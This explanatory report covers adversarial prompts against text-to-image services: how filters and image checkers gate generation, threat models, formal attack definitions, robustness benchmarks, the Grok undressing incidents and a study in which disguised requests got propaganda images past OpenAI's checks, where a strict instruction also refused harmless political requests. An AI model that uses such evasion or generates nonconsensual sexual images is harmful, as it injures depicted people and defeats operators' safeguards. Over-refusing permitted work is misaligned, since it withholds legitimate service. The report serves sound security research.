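# Who attacks text-to-image systems, and where: adversaries and attack surface for adversarial prompts

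## How a text-to-image service turns a prompt into an image

A text-to-image model is a trained neural network that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Anyone can download some of these models, such as Stable Diffusion, which appeared in 2022, and run them at home. Most people instead use a commercial service such as ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, where a company runs the model on its own machines and adds accounts, filters and other software. The model and everything around it make up a text-to-image system. Mediasat's *OpenAI’s new Images 2.6 model can create animated GIFs* (2026) reports that OpenAI counts 4 billion images a week across ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its programming interface.

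Some people who can reach a text-to-image service want an image that its operator forbids. Others want to spoil an image that someone else requested, or to copy data that the service holds. An adversarial prompt is one that a person or program chooses so that the system produces an image its operator or user did not intend. A prompt passes through many stages before the system produces an image, and an adversary may be able to supply or change something at each handover between stages. These places make up the system's attack surface, so an account of the attacks has to begin with how the system handles an ordinary request.

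### From typed words to numbers

The example in this section is the prompt "a white dog plays with a red ball on the green grass", typed into a typical service that runs Stable Diffusion or a model of the same design. Real services skip, merge or reorder some of the stages below.

The user sends the sentence through an account and an interface. The account ties the request to a person or company, which lets the operator bill, set limits and block repeat offenders. The interface determines what is sent with the sentence. OpenAI's *Image generation*, a guide for developers, describes an endpoint that takes a text prompt and returns images, and a tool that generates images as part of a conversation. The user can send the dog sentence to the endpoint by itself, while in a conversation earlier messages may also affect the picture.

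The prompt filter then accepts or rejects the text before the service generates anything. A crude filter looks for words on a list. Better ones compute a score with a trained classifier, or use a language model to compare the request with a written policy. The dog sentence passes any of these filters.

Many services then use a language model to expand the short prompt into a longer one, perhaps "a fluffy white puppy chases a bright red rubber ball across a sunlit lawn", because image models tend to draw better pictures from fuller descriptions. If the service filters only the original prompt, no filter examines the words the language model added, such as "puppy" and "sunlit", so the order of filtering and rewriting matters for security.

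Software then cleans the text, for instance by removing stray spaces or correcting spelling, and the tokenizer splits the result into tokens, the numbered units that the model takes as input. The original twelve words become just over a dozen tokens, well under the 77-token limit of the text encoder in early versions of Stable Diffusion.

That encoder is CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained on pictures and their captions so that a picture and a fitting caption receive similar vectors. It computes the text embedding from the tokens. This embedding is a row of vectors that guides all the later steps. Each vector reflects a token and its context, which can help the model attach "white" to the dog and "red" to the ball, but the model often fails to do so. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, collect evidence that Stable Diffusion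 has trouble drawing several objects from one prompt and giving each its own properties. A red dog with a white ball is therefore weak evidence of an attack, since the model can produce one from an ordinary prompt.

### From noise to a picture

Stable Diffusion generates images in a compressed space. It uses a pretrained image autoencoder, whose encoder compresses a picture into a smaller array of numbers, called the diffusion latent, and whose decoder turns such an array back into a close copy of the picture. When someone requests a new image, there is no picture to compress, so the service fills the initial latent, $z_T$, with random Gaussian noise. The same prompt with different noise produces a different image.

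The denoiser is the network that removes this noise, and its training explains what it can do. Developers take a captioned picture, compress it, and add a known amount of random noise $\epsilon$ to the latent. The amount depends on a step number $t$: a little noise at low steps, almost nothing but noise at the highest, $T$. The network $\epsilon_\theta$, whose weights are $\theta$, must then estimate the noise. Training lowers the average squared error of the estimate:

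$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)\rVert^2\right]$$

The denoiser $\epsilon_\theta$ takes the noisy latent $z_t$, the step $t$, and the text embedding $c$ as inputs. A network that can estimate the noise added to a picture of a dog, given the words "white dog", has learned a good deal about what white dogs look like.

The words reach the latent through an operation that goes by the name of cross-attention, which Wei, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible Diffusion*, write as

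$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Here the queries $Q$ come from the partly denoised image, the keys $K$ and values $V$ come from the text embedding, and $d$ is the length of each query and key vector. For each region of the image, the network computes a weight for each token and updates the region with a weighted mixture of the tokens' values. For a region at the bottom of the frame, most of the weight might be on "green" and "grass".

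Left to itself, a denoiser follows the prompt rather loosely. Services correct for this with classifier-free guidance. At every step the denoiser makes two estimates, one with the embedding of the real prompt and one with an empty condition, $\varnothing$, and the sampler combines them:

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \varnothing) + w\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \varnothing)\big]$$

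The guidance scale $w$ multiplies the term in square brackets, which is the estimate with the prompt minus the estimate without it. At $w = 1$ the formula gives the plain estimate for the prompt, and larger values exaggerate the prompt's influence. Suppose that for one number in the latent the estimate is 0.2 without the prompt and 0.5 with it. At $w = 3$ the guided estimate is 0.2 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.1, which is larger than either of them. High settings make the images follow the text more closely but also make them somewhat less varied.

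The sampler uses $\tilde{\epsilon}$ to compute a slightly cleaner latent, $z_{T-1}$, and repeats this until it reaches $z_0$, which the decoder turns into pixels. In this design the text affects the image at every step, always through $c$, while the random latent enters only at the start. A user of a hosted service can normally influence $c$ only indirectly and has little or no influence on the random latent, but someone who runs the model on their own computer controls both.

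### Two gates around the model

In the last stage before the user sees the dog, the image checker examines the finished picture, and the service withholds the picture if it fails. A gated service therefore returns an image only if the prompt passes the prompt filter and the image passes the checker.

$$S(p) = \begin{cases} I & \text{if } F(p) = 1 \text{ and } C(I) = 1 \\ \text{no image} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

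In this notation $p$ is the prompt, $F$ the prompt filter, $C$ the image checker, $I$ the picture the model draws and $S$ the whole system. A request that fails at $F$ never reaches the model, so no $I$ exists. The distinction between the system $S$ and the model $M$ comes from *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), which points out that operators mostly put their safety mechanisms in the system, while the ability to compose a scene lies in the model. The paper adds two protections to the filter and the checker: a joint check of the request and picture together, and training that makes the model less likely to draw unsafe content.

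If two gates in a row each miss a tenth of harmful requests, and the misses are independent, only one in a hundred gets past both. Independence is a generous assumption, because gates that share training data or a written policy may miss the same requests. Wrongful refusals also add up. Two gates that each wrongly refuse 2% of harmless requests will together, if independent, refuse almost 4% of them.

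The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes how OpenAI arranges these checks in the version of its image generator released in September 2026. According to the card, language models first check the request against policy and refuse violations before anything reaches the image model. A "safety reasoning model", which takes both text and images, then monitors every input to the image tool and examines the output before the user sees it. Using this monitor at both ends lets the service consider intent as well as pixels, but may make it harder to defend the assumption that the checks are independent.

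OpenAI tested the whole system with prompts designed to produce forbidden images. For the larger of the two models, GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, 77.0% of the prompts led to a safe image, the moderation stack blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% produced a violating image that the user would have seen. The previous generation, Images 2.0, had a violation rate of 1.64%, but the difference is not statistically significant. OpenAI cautions that such prompts are far from typical traffic, so the 1.09% rate should not be applied to the billions of images generated each week. The test set was also fixed, whereas a determined person changes the prompt after each refusal.

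The results by subject show why it matters to distinguish the model from the system around it. The gates blocked 11.9% of prompts about hate, while 87.7% produced safe pictures. For sexual content, the gates blocked 89.1% and only 10.4% produced safe pictures. Protection in that category depends almost entirely on software outside the image model, and the same model without that software would presumably behave very differently. The gates' effectiveness also varies by subject. They blocked about 170 requests for sexual content for each violating picture they let through, but only three to four in the category of violent and nonviolent wrongdoing. Automated labels and uneven sample sizes make these ratios imprecise, but the gap is wide.

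The same model can also be part of several systems. OpenAI's developer reference lists a moderation setting for its GPT image models with two values, "low" and "auto". Changing this setting alters the system but not the model's weights, so a test result for one setting may not hold for the other.

### Services built on chat models

The path from CLIP to denoiser to decoder describes Stable Diffusion well, and most of the published research on attacks studies this design, but the largest services have moved to other designs. Google's image generators now belong to its Gemini family of chat models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (2026), a model card from June, describes a "natively multimodal" model, meaning that a single model handles several kinds of input. It takes text, images, audio and video, and returns images and text. A larger model in the family accepts up to a million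 tokens of text and images, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026), while CLIP accepts 77. A user could therefore submit a long conversation, a stack of documents and several photographs along with the sentence about the dog.

OpenAI has disclosed less about how its image model works. When it launched Images 2.0 in April 2026, it did not say whether the model uses diffusion, an autoregressive method (which produces an image piece by piece, predicting each piece from those before it) or a mixture, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's new image model reasons before it draws*. The service may or may not have close counterparts to the initial latent, the denoising steps and the guidance formula.

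OpenAI does describe substantial work before the drawing starts. In the "thinking mode" of Images 2.0, the system reasons about the request, can search the web, and turns a basic prompt into a worked-out picture, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026). Images 2.6, released in November, lets developers set how much the model plans a scene before generating it, Mediasat reports. For the dog prompt, rewriting then becomes part of a longer process, rather than a small separate program between the filter and the tokenizer. That process may draw on the conversation so far, uploaded pictures, and web pages that strangers wrote.

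That widens the attack surface at the input. It also gives the operator more places to intervene, because a model that can hold a conversation can decline a request in words. For Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, Google DeepMind lists safety measures that shape the model (training data filtering, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning) as well as product-level safety filtering, which is part of the system around the model.

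The change of design limits what we can conclude from older experiments. Zhang, Hu and colleagues surveyed work up to June 2024 and found that most attacks and defences used Stable Diffusion, which was open and very widely deployed. Findings about Stable Diffusion's text encoder or latents may not carry over to a Gemini or ChatGPT image model. Findings about prompt filters and image checkers probably carry over better, since services of both designs have them, though the newer checks are far more capable than a word list.

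### What a threat model has to state

A service can be judged secure only against a specified adversary. A threat model describes that adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and what the defender protects. The common vocabulary comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose current taxonomy is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (March 2025). It sorts attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life cycle at which they occur, and the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. Sorting by life-cycle stage separates planting pictures in the training data from typing a prompt into the finished product.

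A Podbean summary of the taxonomy lists four broad attacker objectives. With the dog prompt, an attack on availability prevents the user from getting a picture, while an attack on integrity delivers the wrong one, such as a black cat. A privacy attack reveals the prompt to an outsider or recovers a photograph from the training data. Misuse, an objective specific to generative AI, means getting the service to make something its operator prohibits.

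For an image service it helps to write down two further things from general security practice, the protected asset and the trust boundary.

| Element | What it settles | Examples for an image service |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | What the adversary wants to bring about | A prohibited picture; a spoiled picture for another user; a copy of private data |
| Knowledge | What the adversary can see | Returned images only; the weights of one component; everything |
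| Capability | What the adversary can supply or change, and how often | A prompt, an uploaded photograph, a training image, a model file; ten requests or ten million |
| Protected asset | What the defender wants to keep from harm | People whom a picture could injure; a user's prompts and account; model weights; computing time |
| Trust boundary | Where material from someone the defender does not control reaches a component that acts on it | The prompt box; the upload button; a web page that a search retrieves; a downloaded model |

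Attackers are usually classified by how much they know about the system. An attacker with black-box access can submit inputs and see outputs but cannot see the model's internals. Wei and colleagues regard this as the hardest and most realistic position for an attacker. White-box access means access to a component's weights and internal values, which is routine for open models. Wei and colleagues place grey-box attackers between the two: they can extract the denoiser's intermediate output at each step but cannot read its parameters. An attacker can have different levels of access to different components. Someone with only black-box access to a commercial service may still study a public model as a substitute, called a surrogate model, and hope that attacks that work on it also work on the service.

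The attacker's capabilities need equally firm limits, or a measured result has no clear meaning. Zhang, Liang and colleagues allow their attacker a single round of ordinary text or image input, and exclude altered weights, poisoned training data and computer-optimised prompts. A defence that works within those limits might still fail against an attacker who can make a thousand attempts.

Which controls are relevant depends on the asset being protected. Suppose a faulty or malicious browser extension replaces "white" with "black" in the dog sentence before it leaves the user's computer. The prompt filter correctly passes the sentence, and the image checker correctly passes a pleasant picture of a black dog. Both controls protect the public and the operator from prohibited pictures, but the injured party here is the user, whose request crossed a trust boundary that the operator does not see.

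Three groups of adversaries can exploit these openings: users who attack the service they are using, third parties who can alter the prompt, the model or the account, and people who use automated scripts to collect prompts, images and training data.

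## What makes a prompt adversarial

Researchers use the term "adversarial prompt" for three kinds of text. A user who wants a forbidden picture needs wording that gets past the operator's checks. A third party who wants to spoil someone else's picture needs a change to the prompt so small that nobody notices it. The term also covers text that reads as one thing but produces a picture of another. Each kind needs its own definition because each has a different test of success.

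### Three definitions

A small change to the text can wrongly change the picture. *Character As Pixels* (2023) gives a harmless example, in which slightly altered characters in the prompt turn a brown dog white. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Text-to-image Diffusion Models against Real-world Attacks*, define such an attack as the solution to an optimisation problem:

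$$\max_{p'} \; D\big(P(I \mid p') \,\|\, P(I \mid p)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(p,p') \le k$$

Here $p$ is the original prompt and $p'$ the changed one. $P(I \mid p)$ is the distribution of images that the model generates from $p$ as the random noise varies, and $D$ measures how far two such distributions differ. The formula compares distributions because a single odd image could be due to the noise alone. $d$ is the distance between the two texts, and $k$ is the largest distance allowed. A common choice for $d$ is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions or replacements that turns one text into the other. For example, "daog" is at distance 1 from "dog".

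The formula doesn't account for meaning, but a change counts as an attack only if $p'$ still describes the same picture as $p$. Gao and colleagues try to guarantee this by allowing only errors people really make: typos, look-alike characters and sound-alike spellings.

A disguised prompt yields a picture that the adversary chose in advance, although the text reads as something else. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *RIATIG*, state the problem with a constraint:

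$$\arg\max_{p^*} \; \mathrm{sim}\big(M(p^*), I_0\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{dist}(p^*, p_0) > \eta$$

Suppose the adversary wants a picture of a clock on a tower. $I_0$ is that target picture, $p_0$ is its plain prompt, "a clock on a tower", and $M(p^*)$ is the picture that the model $M$ generates from a candidate text $p^*$. The function $\mathrm{sim}$ measures how similar two pictures are in content, and $\mathrm{dist}$ measures how far apart two texts are in meaning. The solution is the candidate whose picture is most similar to $I_0$, among those whose distance from $p_0$ exceeds a threshold $\eta$. This constraint rules out the plain prompt, which would otherwise be an excellent answer, because its distance from itself is zero. If $\eta$ is 0.3, a light rewording at distance 0.1 is also excluded, while a text at distance 0.4 qualifies.

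In their formulas, Gao and colleagues look for a very small change in the text that causes a large change in the picture, while Liu and colleagues look for a large change in the text that leaves the picture almost the same.

An evading prompt passes the checks and yields a prohibited picture. With $F$ and $C$ again standing for the prompt filter and the image checker, let $H(I) = 1$ if the picture $I$ breaks the operator's policy, as a careful human judge would apply it. The attack succeeds when

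$$F(p) = 1, \quad C(I) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad H(I) = 1.$$

An adversarial prompt doesn't have to look innocent. A blunt request qualifies if the filter misses it. If the checker withholds the image, the attempt fails, even though the model generated what the user wanted. Whether a prompt is adversarial therefore depends on the system and when the prompt is used, and an operator can make an evading prompt harmless by updating a filter, without changing the model.

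Researchers use the label "targeted" for these attacks in different ways. In their survey, Zhang, Hu and colleagues call an attack "untargeted" if it only pushes the picture away from what the clean prompt would give, and "targeted" if it gets malicious content past safeguards. They connect untargeted attacks with robustness and targeted attacks with safety. Liu and colleagues use "targeted" for attacks that aim at any picture chosen in advance, such as a clock. A success rate for "targeted attacks" may therefore have nothing to do with forbidden pictures.

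### One damaging typo, or the share of typos that do damage

The maximum in the formula of Gao and colleagues makes it a worst-case measure, since it looks for the most damaging change within the limit. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *ProTIP*, object that worst-case tests, and simpler tests of whether any damaging change exists at all, give no idea how robust a model is once someone has found one. They propose a probabilistic measure:

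$$R(p,\gamma) = \sum_{p' :\; s(T(p),\,T(p')) \,\ge\, \gamma} \mathbb{1}\big[P(I \mid p') = P(I \mid p)\big] \, \Pr(p')$$

$T$ is CLIP's text encoder and $s$ is the similarity of two embeddings. The threshold $\gamma$ is the lowest similarity at which the changed prompt still counts as having the same meaning. $\Pr(p')$ is the chance that a random typo process produces $p'$ next, and the bracketed term is 1 if the distribution of images stays the same and 0 otherwise. $R$ is the probability that a random small change that preserves meaning also leaves the distribution of images unchanged.

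Nobody can observe the two distributions directly, so ProTIP generates images from both prompts and scores how well each image matches the original prompt. It counts a typo as damaging if the scores for the changed prompt are significantly lower. This test is narrower than the definition. A typo that turned every dog into a poodle would change the distribution, but the images would still match "a white dog", so ProTIP probably wouldn't count the typo as damaging.

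Suppose that testers try 200 random typos in the dog prompt and find 170 harmless. Their estimate of $R$ is 170/200, or 0.85. To see how far they can trust it, they can use ProTIP's error bound, which remains valid even if they decide during the test when to stop:

$$e = \sqrt{\frac{0.6 \ln(\log_{1.1} n + 1) + \tfrac{1}{1.8}\ln(24/\sigma)}{n}}$$

With $n = 200$ typos and a 5% chance of error ($\sigma = 0.05$), $e$ is about 0.17, so the testers can be 95% confident only that $R$ is at least 0.68. ProTIP's experiments set a target of 0.8. To show that the dog prompt meets it, the testers would need more than 2,400 typos with the same share harmless. That invented share is close to a real result. For one prompt given to Stable Diffusion 1.5, with a tenth of the words altered, Zhang, Tang and colleagues found 347 of 400 changes harmless, or 87%.

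At a score of 0.85, about one typo in seven spoils a careless typist's picture. An attacker who can try ten random typos, one at a time, and look at the results has an 80% chance that at least one does damage ($1 - 0.85^{10}$), and an attacker who searches methodically should do better than chance. The probabilistic measure therefore suits a service where honest error is the main concern. The worst case is a more accurate measure against a deliberate adversary who can retry, and the threat model should include the number of tries.

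### Honest typos and invented words

An adversarial prompt is one that somebody chooses for its effect. A malicious browser extension that changes "dog" to "daog" creates an adversarial prompt, while the same typo made by accident is a failure of robustness. ProTIP uses the looser term "adversarial example" for both, and the difference hardly matters to an engineer repairing the model. Anyone counting attacks does need to separate the two, which is difficult because the text alone gives no evidence of intent.

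Models also fail on prompts that contain no errors. *MetaLogic* (2025) compares pictures that DALL-E 3 and Flux.dev generate from logically equivalent prompts, such as "a dog and a ball" and "a ball and a dog". When only the order changed in this way, the pictures failed to match in 54% of cases. Some mismatches, such as a missing object, are clear errors. Others are shifts in position, which seem doubtful as failures when the prompt does not say where the dog should stand.

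Invented words are harder to classify. A user might coin the word "puppycorn" and get a picture of a puppy with a horn. Liu and colleagues describe earlier work on strings that look like gibberish to a person but for which an image model draws a recognisable kind of object. These strings fit the definition of a disguised prompt only loosely, because they have no apparent meaning rather than a misleading one. Whether an invented word disguises a request seems to depend on whether a human reader, or a filter that stands in for one, could guess the picture from it. "Puppycorn" disguises nothing because a reader could guess the picture. An opaque string becomes an adversarial prompt when somebody uses it to hide what they are asking for.

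### Prompts that are harmful for non-obvious reasons

Some prompts produce an offensive picture even though they contain no typos, strange words or forbidden terms. In *Adversarial Nibbler*, Quaye, Parrish and colleagues (2024) call a prompt "implicitly adversarial" when its text seems safe but the image is unsafe, and the reason for the failure is not obvious. For example, the prompt may name something harmless that looks like something harmful.

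The researchers collected such prompts through a public competition between July and October 2023. A participant typed a prompt, looked at up to 12 images from five models (DALL-E 2 and four versions of Stable Diffusion), picked a harmful one, and answered four questions about the prompt and the harm. The site recorded 214 people trying prompts, and 88 of them submitted 1,518 prompt-image pairs. Five raters from a pool of 14 trained in safety annotation then judged each pair.

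The scoring rule makes the definition a matter of degree. A submission earned 0.2 points for each rater who judged the prompt safe and the image unsafe, for a score between 0 and 1. The published breakdown implies that only about 31% of submissions combined a prompt that most raters called safe with an image that most did not call safe. The other pairs may still show real failures, but raters often recognized the purpose of the prompt, and such prompts are not implicitly adversarial in the intended sense.

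Raters and participants also disagreed about what counts as harm. Participants marked 407 images as showing stereotypes or bias, while three or more raters agreed on that label for only 3. Quaye and colleagues think this reflects differences in background and experience. That is plausible, and they acknowledge that their raters were probably much less diverse than the participants. Whatever the reason, writing the policy verdict as $H(I)$ in the definition of an evading prompt makes it look much more settled than it is.

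Participants labeled half of the submissions "no concrete attack used". They still chose these prompts for their effect, because they were looking for failures. An unsuspecting user who typed the same words would get a harmful image without being an adversary.

### Two safe concepts that are harmful together

In 164 of the competition's submissions, participants reported an unsafe combination of safe concepts. A majority of raters chose that label once. Zhang, Liang and colleagues built a test set for this type of failure alone, called TwoHamsters, after an animal that lives peacefully until someone adds a second one. A dog on a winner's podium shows harmlessly how the mechanism works: neither the dog nor the podium means "champion", but the two together do. In TwoHamsters the combined meaning is hateful, violent or otherwise against policy. For two concepts $v_1$ and $v_2$, the condition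 is

$$\mathrm{safe}(v_1) = 1, \quad \mathrm{safe}(v_2) = 1, \quad \mathrm{safe}\big(M(v_1 \oplus v_2)\big) = 0,$$

where $\oplus$ means that the model draws both in one scene.

The set has 20,073 prompts built on 51 pairs of concepts. Of these, 5,851 are for pictures that combine a harmful pair, and 11,702 are for pictures of a single concept, to check that the model can draw it and that it is harmless alone. A language model generated candidate pairs and wrote the prompts, and three experts checked the results. The researchers then tested 13 models, ten that take only text and three that also accept images.

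An unsafe picture counts against a model only if both concepts appear in it, which leads to four measures. The unsafe alignment rate is the share of harmful-pair prompts for which the model draws both concepts, whether or not the result is harmful. The safe alignment rate is the same share for harmless pairs, so it measures ordinary skill. The defence rate is the share of harmful-pair prompts that do not produce a picture with both concepts and the harmful meaning. The conditional defence rate is the share of safe pictures among those in which both concepts appear.

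| Model | Unsafe alignment | Safe alignment | Defence rate | Conditional defence rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 48.59% | 57.60% | 58.54% | 14.67% |
| SDXL | 76.78% | 89.80% | 28.45% | 6.81% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 93.43% | 96.60% | 9.45% | 3.09% |
| FLUX.1 | 99.35% | 99.40% | 1.57% | 0.93% |
| GPT-image-2 (510 text prompts) | 87.75% | 98.19% | 15.95% | 4.22% |

FLUX.1 drew both concepts for about 5,813 of the 5,851 prompts, and only about 54 of those pictures were safe. Stable Diffusion 1.4 avoided producing an unsafe combination in 58.54% of cases, mostly because it failed to draw both concepts in 51.41% of cases. Only the remaining 7 percentage points came from safe pictures that contained both. Zhang, Liang and colleagues conclude that models that follow instructions better are more exposed to this risk, and they report that existing defences gave only limited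 protection.

FLUX.1's figures should be treated with caution because the researchers used FLUX.1 to select the test prompts. They generated a picture with it for every candidate prompt, threw out about 60,000 of some 80,000 prompts, largely because the picture did not match the requested concepts well enough, and had experts remove those whose picture did not show the intended harm. FLUX.1 will naturally do "well" on the remaining prompts because it had already drawn them successfully. The trend from Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 3.5 is better evidence, although an automated classifier judged those pictures, and prompts that suit FLUX.1 may also suit other newer models.

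Zhang, Liang and colleagues say that this failure does not require an adversarial prompt, by which they mean one that is obfuscated or optimised by computer. Under the broader definition, a plainly worded prompt is still adversarial if its writer chose two concepts because their combination would insult someone. It is also an evading prompt if it passes both the filter and the checker.

### Some changes ought to change the picture

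A sceptic may say that many reported attacks on robustness are not attacks at all. Replacing "ball" with "bell" in the dog prompt changes only one character, but the model should then draw a bell. Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) found this problem in their own experiments in *Robustness in Both Domains*. They let a search program change any two characters of a caption, and it turned "bear" into "beer" and "bananas" into "bandanas". The model correctly drew the beer and the bandanas, so the researchers ruled these attacks invalid.

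To fix this, they use a rule from earlier work by Chanakya and colleagues that rejects any change that creates an English word absent from the original. The rule excludes "bell" but allows "daog". It depends on its dictionary, which lacked the abbreviation "grads", so "grass" could still become "grads". It can also reject fair tests. Gao and colleagues list a sound-alike error that turns "a red ball" into "a read ball". The rule would reject this because "read" is an English word, yet most people would see a slip and picture a red ball. The rule is an easier substitute for asking what a reasonable reader would think the writer wanted.

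Gao and colleagues had three annotators rate how well the original picture fitted the original text ($N_1$) and how well the picture from the changed text fitted the original text ($N_2$). They counted an attack as successful if $N_1 - N_2 > 1$, and excluded cases with $N_2 - N_1 > 1$, where the change had improved the match, from the total. With 100 prompts, 4 excluded cases and 72 successes, the success rate would be 72/96, or 75%. A success shows that the picture fits the original text less well, but not whether the changed text still asked for the original picture. If "bear" became "beer" and the model drew a glass of beer, the attack would count as successful. To check what the changed text asked for, annotators would also have to read it by itself and describe the picture they expect.

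The sceptic's point is much weaker for evading prompts, because the problem in almost every TwoHamsters case was that FLUX.1 did what the prompt asked.

### Measuring similarity with the encoder under attack

All three definitions depend on someone's judgement of meaning, and researchers often use CLIP to make that judgement. Stable Diffusion 1.5 encodes prompts with a CLIP text encoder, so the model used for judging shares its design, and sometimes its weights, with the component being tested. The practice is still common. For example, *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) evaluates robustness using CLIPScore, a measure of how well an image matches a description, before and after a change to the text.

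ProTIP uses CLIP twice, once to decide which typos preserve the prompt's meaning and once to score the pictures. Critics who repeat others' objections worry about the first use less often than they should.

If a typo moves the encoder's embedding so far that the similarity falls below $\gamma$, the test discards the typo as a change of meaning, even if any person would still understand the prompt. The typos that remain are those the encoder already handles fairly well, so the measured robustness may be too high. RIATIG's search has the opposite weakness, because it also uses CLIP to measure $\mathrm{dist}$. A misspelled version of the plain prompt may be far from it in CLIP's embedding space and count as disguised, even though a human reader would recognise it at once.

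Scoring the pictures is easier to defend. CLIPScore compares the picture with the original prompt, so the typo is never fed to the scoring encoder. Researchers can also score with a different network from the one they attack. Gao and colleagues used one CLIP model in the attack and a closely related one in the evaluation. Abad Rocamora and colleagues attacked the larger encoders inside Stable Diffusion and scored the results with a smaller CLIP model. This guards against overfitting to one set of weights, but not against weaknesses that the whole family shares. Abad Rocamora and colleagues cite evidence that CLIP treats a sentence rather like a bag of words. Such a model may give a red dog with a white ball nearly the same score as a white dog with a red ball.

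Liu and colleagues used ViLT, a separate image-and-text model, for their final evaluation. They gave it each generated picture with 100 captions, one of which described the target, and counted a success if ViLT ranked that caption first or, more leniently, in the top three. Random guessing would meet the stricter criterion 1% of the time and the more lenient one 3% of the time. In their larger test, of 50 prompts on each of two models, 84% and 90% met the stricter criterion. The test evaluated only the pictures, so these figures don't show whether a person would have found the prompts misleading.

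Human rating avoids the circularity and is still needed despite newer automated judges. *Imag-Eval* (2026) reports that automated answers about whether a picture was cohesive rarely agreed with people more than 70% of the time, even after several attempts to improve them. But human rating is slow and expensive, and a ProTIP test may need many pictures for each of several hundred typos. A workable compromise is to have a model score everything and people rate a random sample, including some of the typos that the similarity threshold excluded.

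## Users who attack the service they are using

A malicious user of an image service does not need to break in, because they already have an account and the service is built to accept text from users. But the operator can usually see every request and can close the account. Malicious users differ mainly in how much of the system they can see and how much work they are willing to do.

| User | Goal | Knowledge | Cost | Exposure to detection |
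|---|---|---|---|---|
| Types ordinary language | Usually one picture, often of a real person | Returned images and refusals | Minutes, often no money | Few requests, but the intent may be plain in the logs |
| Reuses prompts that others found | The same picture without trial and error | Black-box access and a prompt that has worked before | Almost nothing | Few refusals, though the operator can learn to recognise the prompt |
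| Pays for many automated queries | A supply of working prompts | Black-box access and a record of thousands of results | Hundreds of dollars | High: thousands of requests, most of them failures |
| Prepares offline on a surrogate model | Prompts that work when first submitted | White-box access to the surrogate, black-box access to the target | Computing time and expertise | None during preparation |
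| Runs open weights | Unlimited pictures without checks | White-box access to everything | A suitable computer | None by an operator; others may notice the pictures if they spread |

### Plain requests to a permissive service

Around the start of 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X, did great harm without evading any safeguards. They posted photographs of real people and asked Grok to undress them, using what *UK regulator opens probe into X over sexualised AI imagery* (The Star, 2026) calls "simple text prompts". Some of these people were children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of images of child sexual abuse at 23,000 or more.

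AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) describes a sample of 20,000 images that Grok generated between 25 December and 1 January. About half showed people in minimal attire. Computer Weekly puts the share at 53% and reports that 81% of those images showed people who presented as women. Minimal attire is a rough measure of abuse, because some users may have asked for beach pictures of themselves or invented people.

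The British online safety regulator, Ofcom (2026), opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January, and X had announced new restrictions by 15 January. AI Forensics found that the share of images with minimal attire had already fallen below 10% by 13–14 January. This quick fall suggests that X could have had these safeguards from the start. Grok's own website and app kept producing far more explicit pictures, including full nudity, so the restrictions did not cover every way of using the service. In October, Ofcom had still not decided whether X had broken the law. By then Grok's developer had limited pornographic content for British users, according to *UK regulator reviews X’s compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026), which also reports that Reuters had found Grok sexualising pictures of people even after users said the subjects had not consented.

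A blunt request of this kind is an adversarial prompt only if the operator's policy forbids the picture. If the policy allows it, the user has not attacked the service, but the person in the photograph suffers the same harm. That person may have no account and may never have agreed to any terms, so they belong among the protected assets whatever the operator permits.

AI Forensics found a similar pattern when it set up decoy image editors on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The decoys recorded requests but never returned a picture, and they logged more than 1,000 prompts in seven days. According to IBTimes UK's *One Prompt Was Enough to 'Undress' Women and Children*, 73% of the prompts were sexual, and 83% of those were attempts to undress someone, or about six in ten of all prompts. People who look for a little-known image editor are hardly typical of the public, and a few persistent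 visitors may account for many of the prompts.

Many such users seem to have weak motives. Infobae's *Un método de ataque logró que ChatGPT generara desnudos* (2026) describes a Google survey of internet users in the United States, Australia and the United Kingdom. Among those who admitted making nude images with AI, about a third said they were experimenting with the technology, and 20% said they did it for fun or as a joke. Someone with so little at stake would probably give up after a refusal or two, so even an imperfect filter should prevent much of this abuse.

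### Rewording a refused request

A user whose prompt is refused can reword it. In January 2026 researchers published a test of how well this works for political images, described in Help Net Security's *How AI image tools can be tricked into making political propaganda*. They wrote 240 prompts for scenes that could serve as propaganda, involving 36 public figures, and submitted them through the web interfaces of GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, which all used the same OpenAI image generator. None of the 240 prompts succeeded in plain English. When the researchers disguised the same requests, the success rates on the three systems were 68%, 76% and 86%.

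However, the disguises took work to create. A cruder version, which made an important choice at random, succeeded less than 32% of the time on every system. A user who improvises would probably succeed less often than the highest figures suggest.

The researchers also tried two controls. Converting each prompt to a standard form before checking it reduced the success rate to between 14% and 18%. Giving the system a strict instruction stopped every attempt, but in some cases the system also refused every harmless political request in the test. An operator could accept those refusals in a children's drawing app, but hardly in a service that newspapers use.

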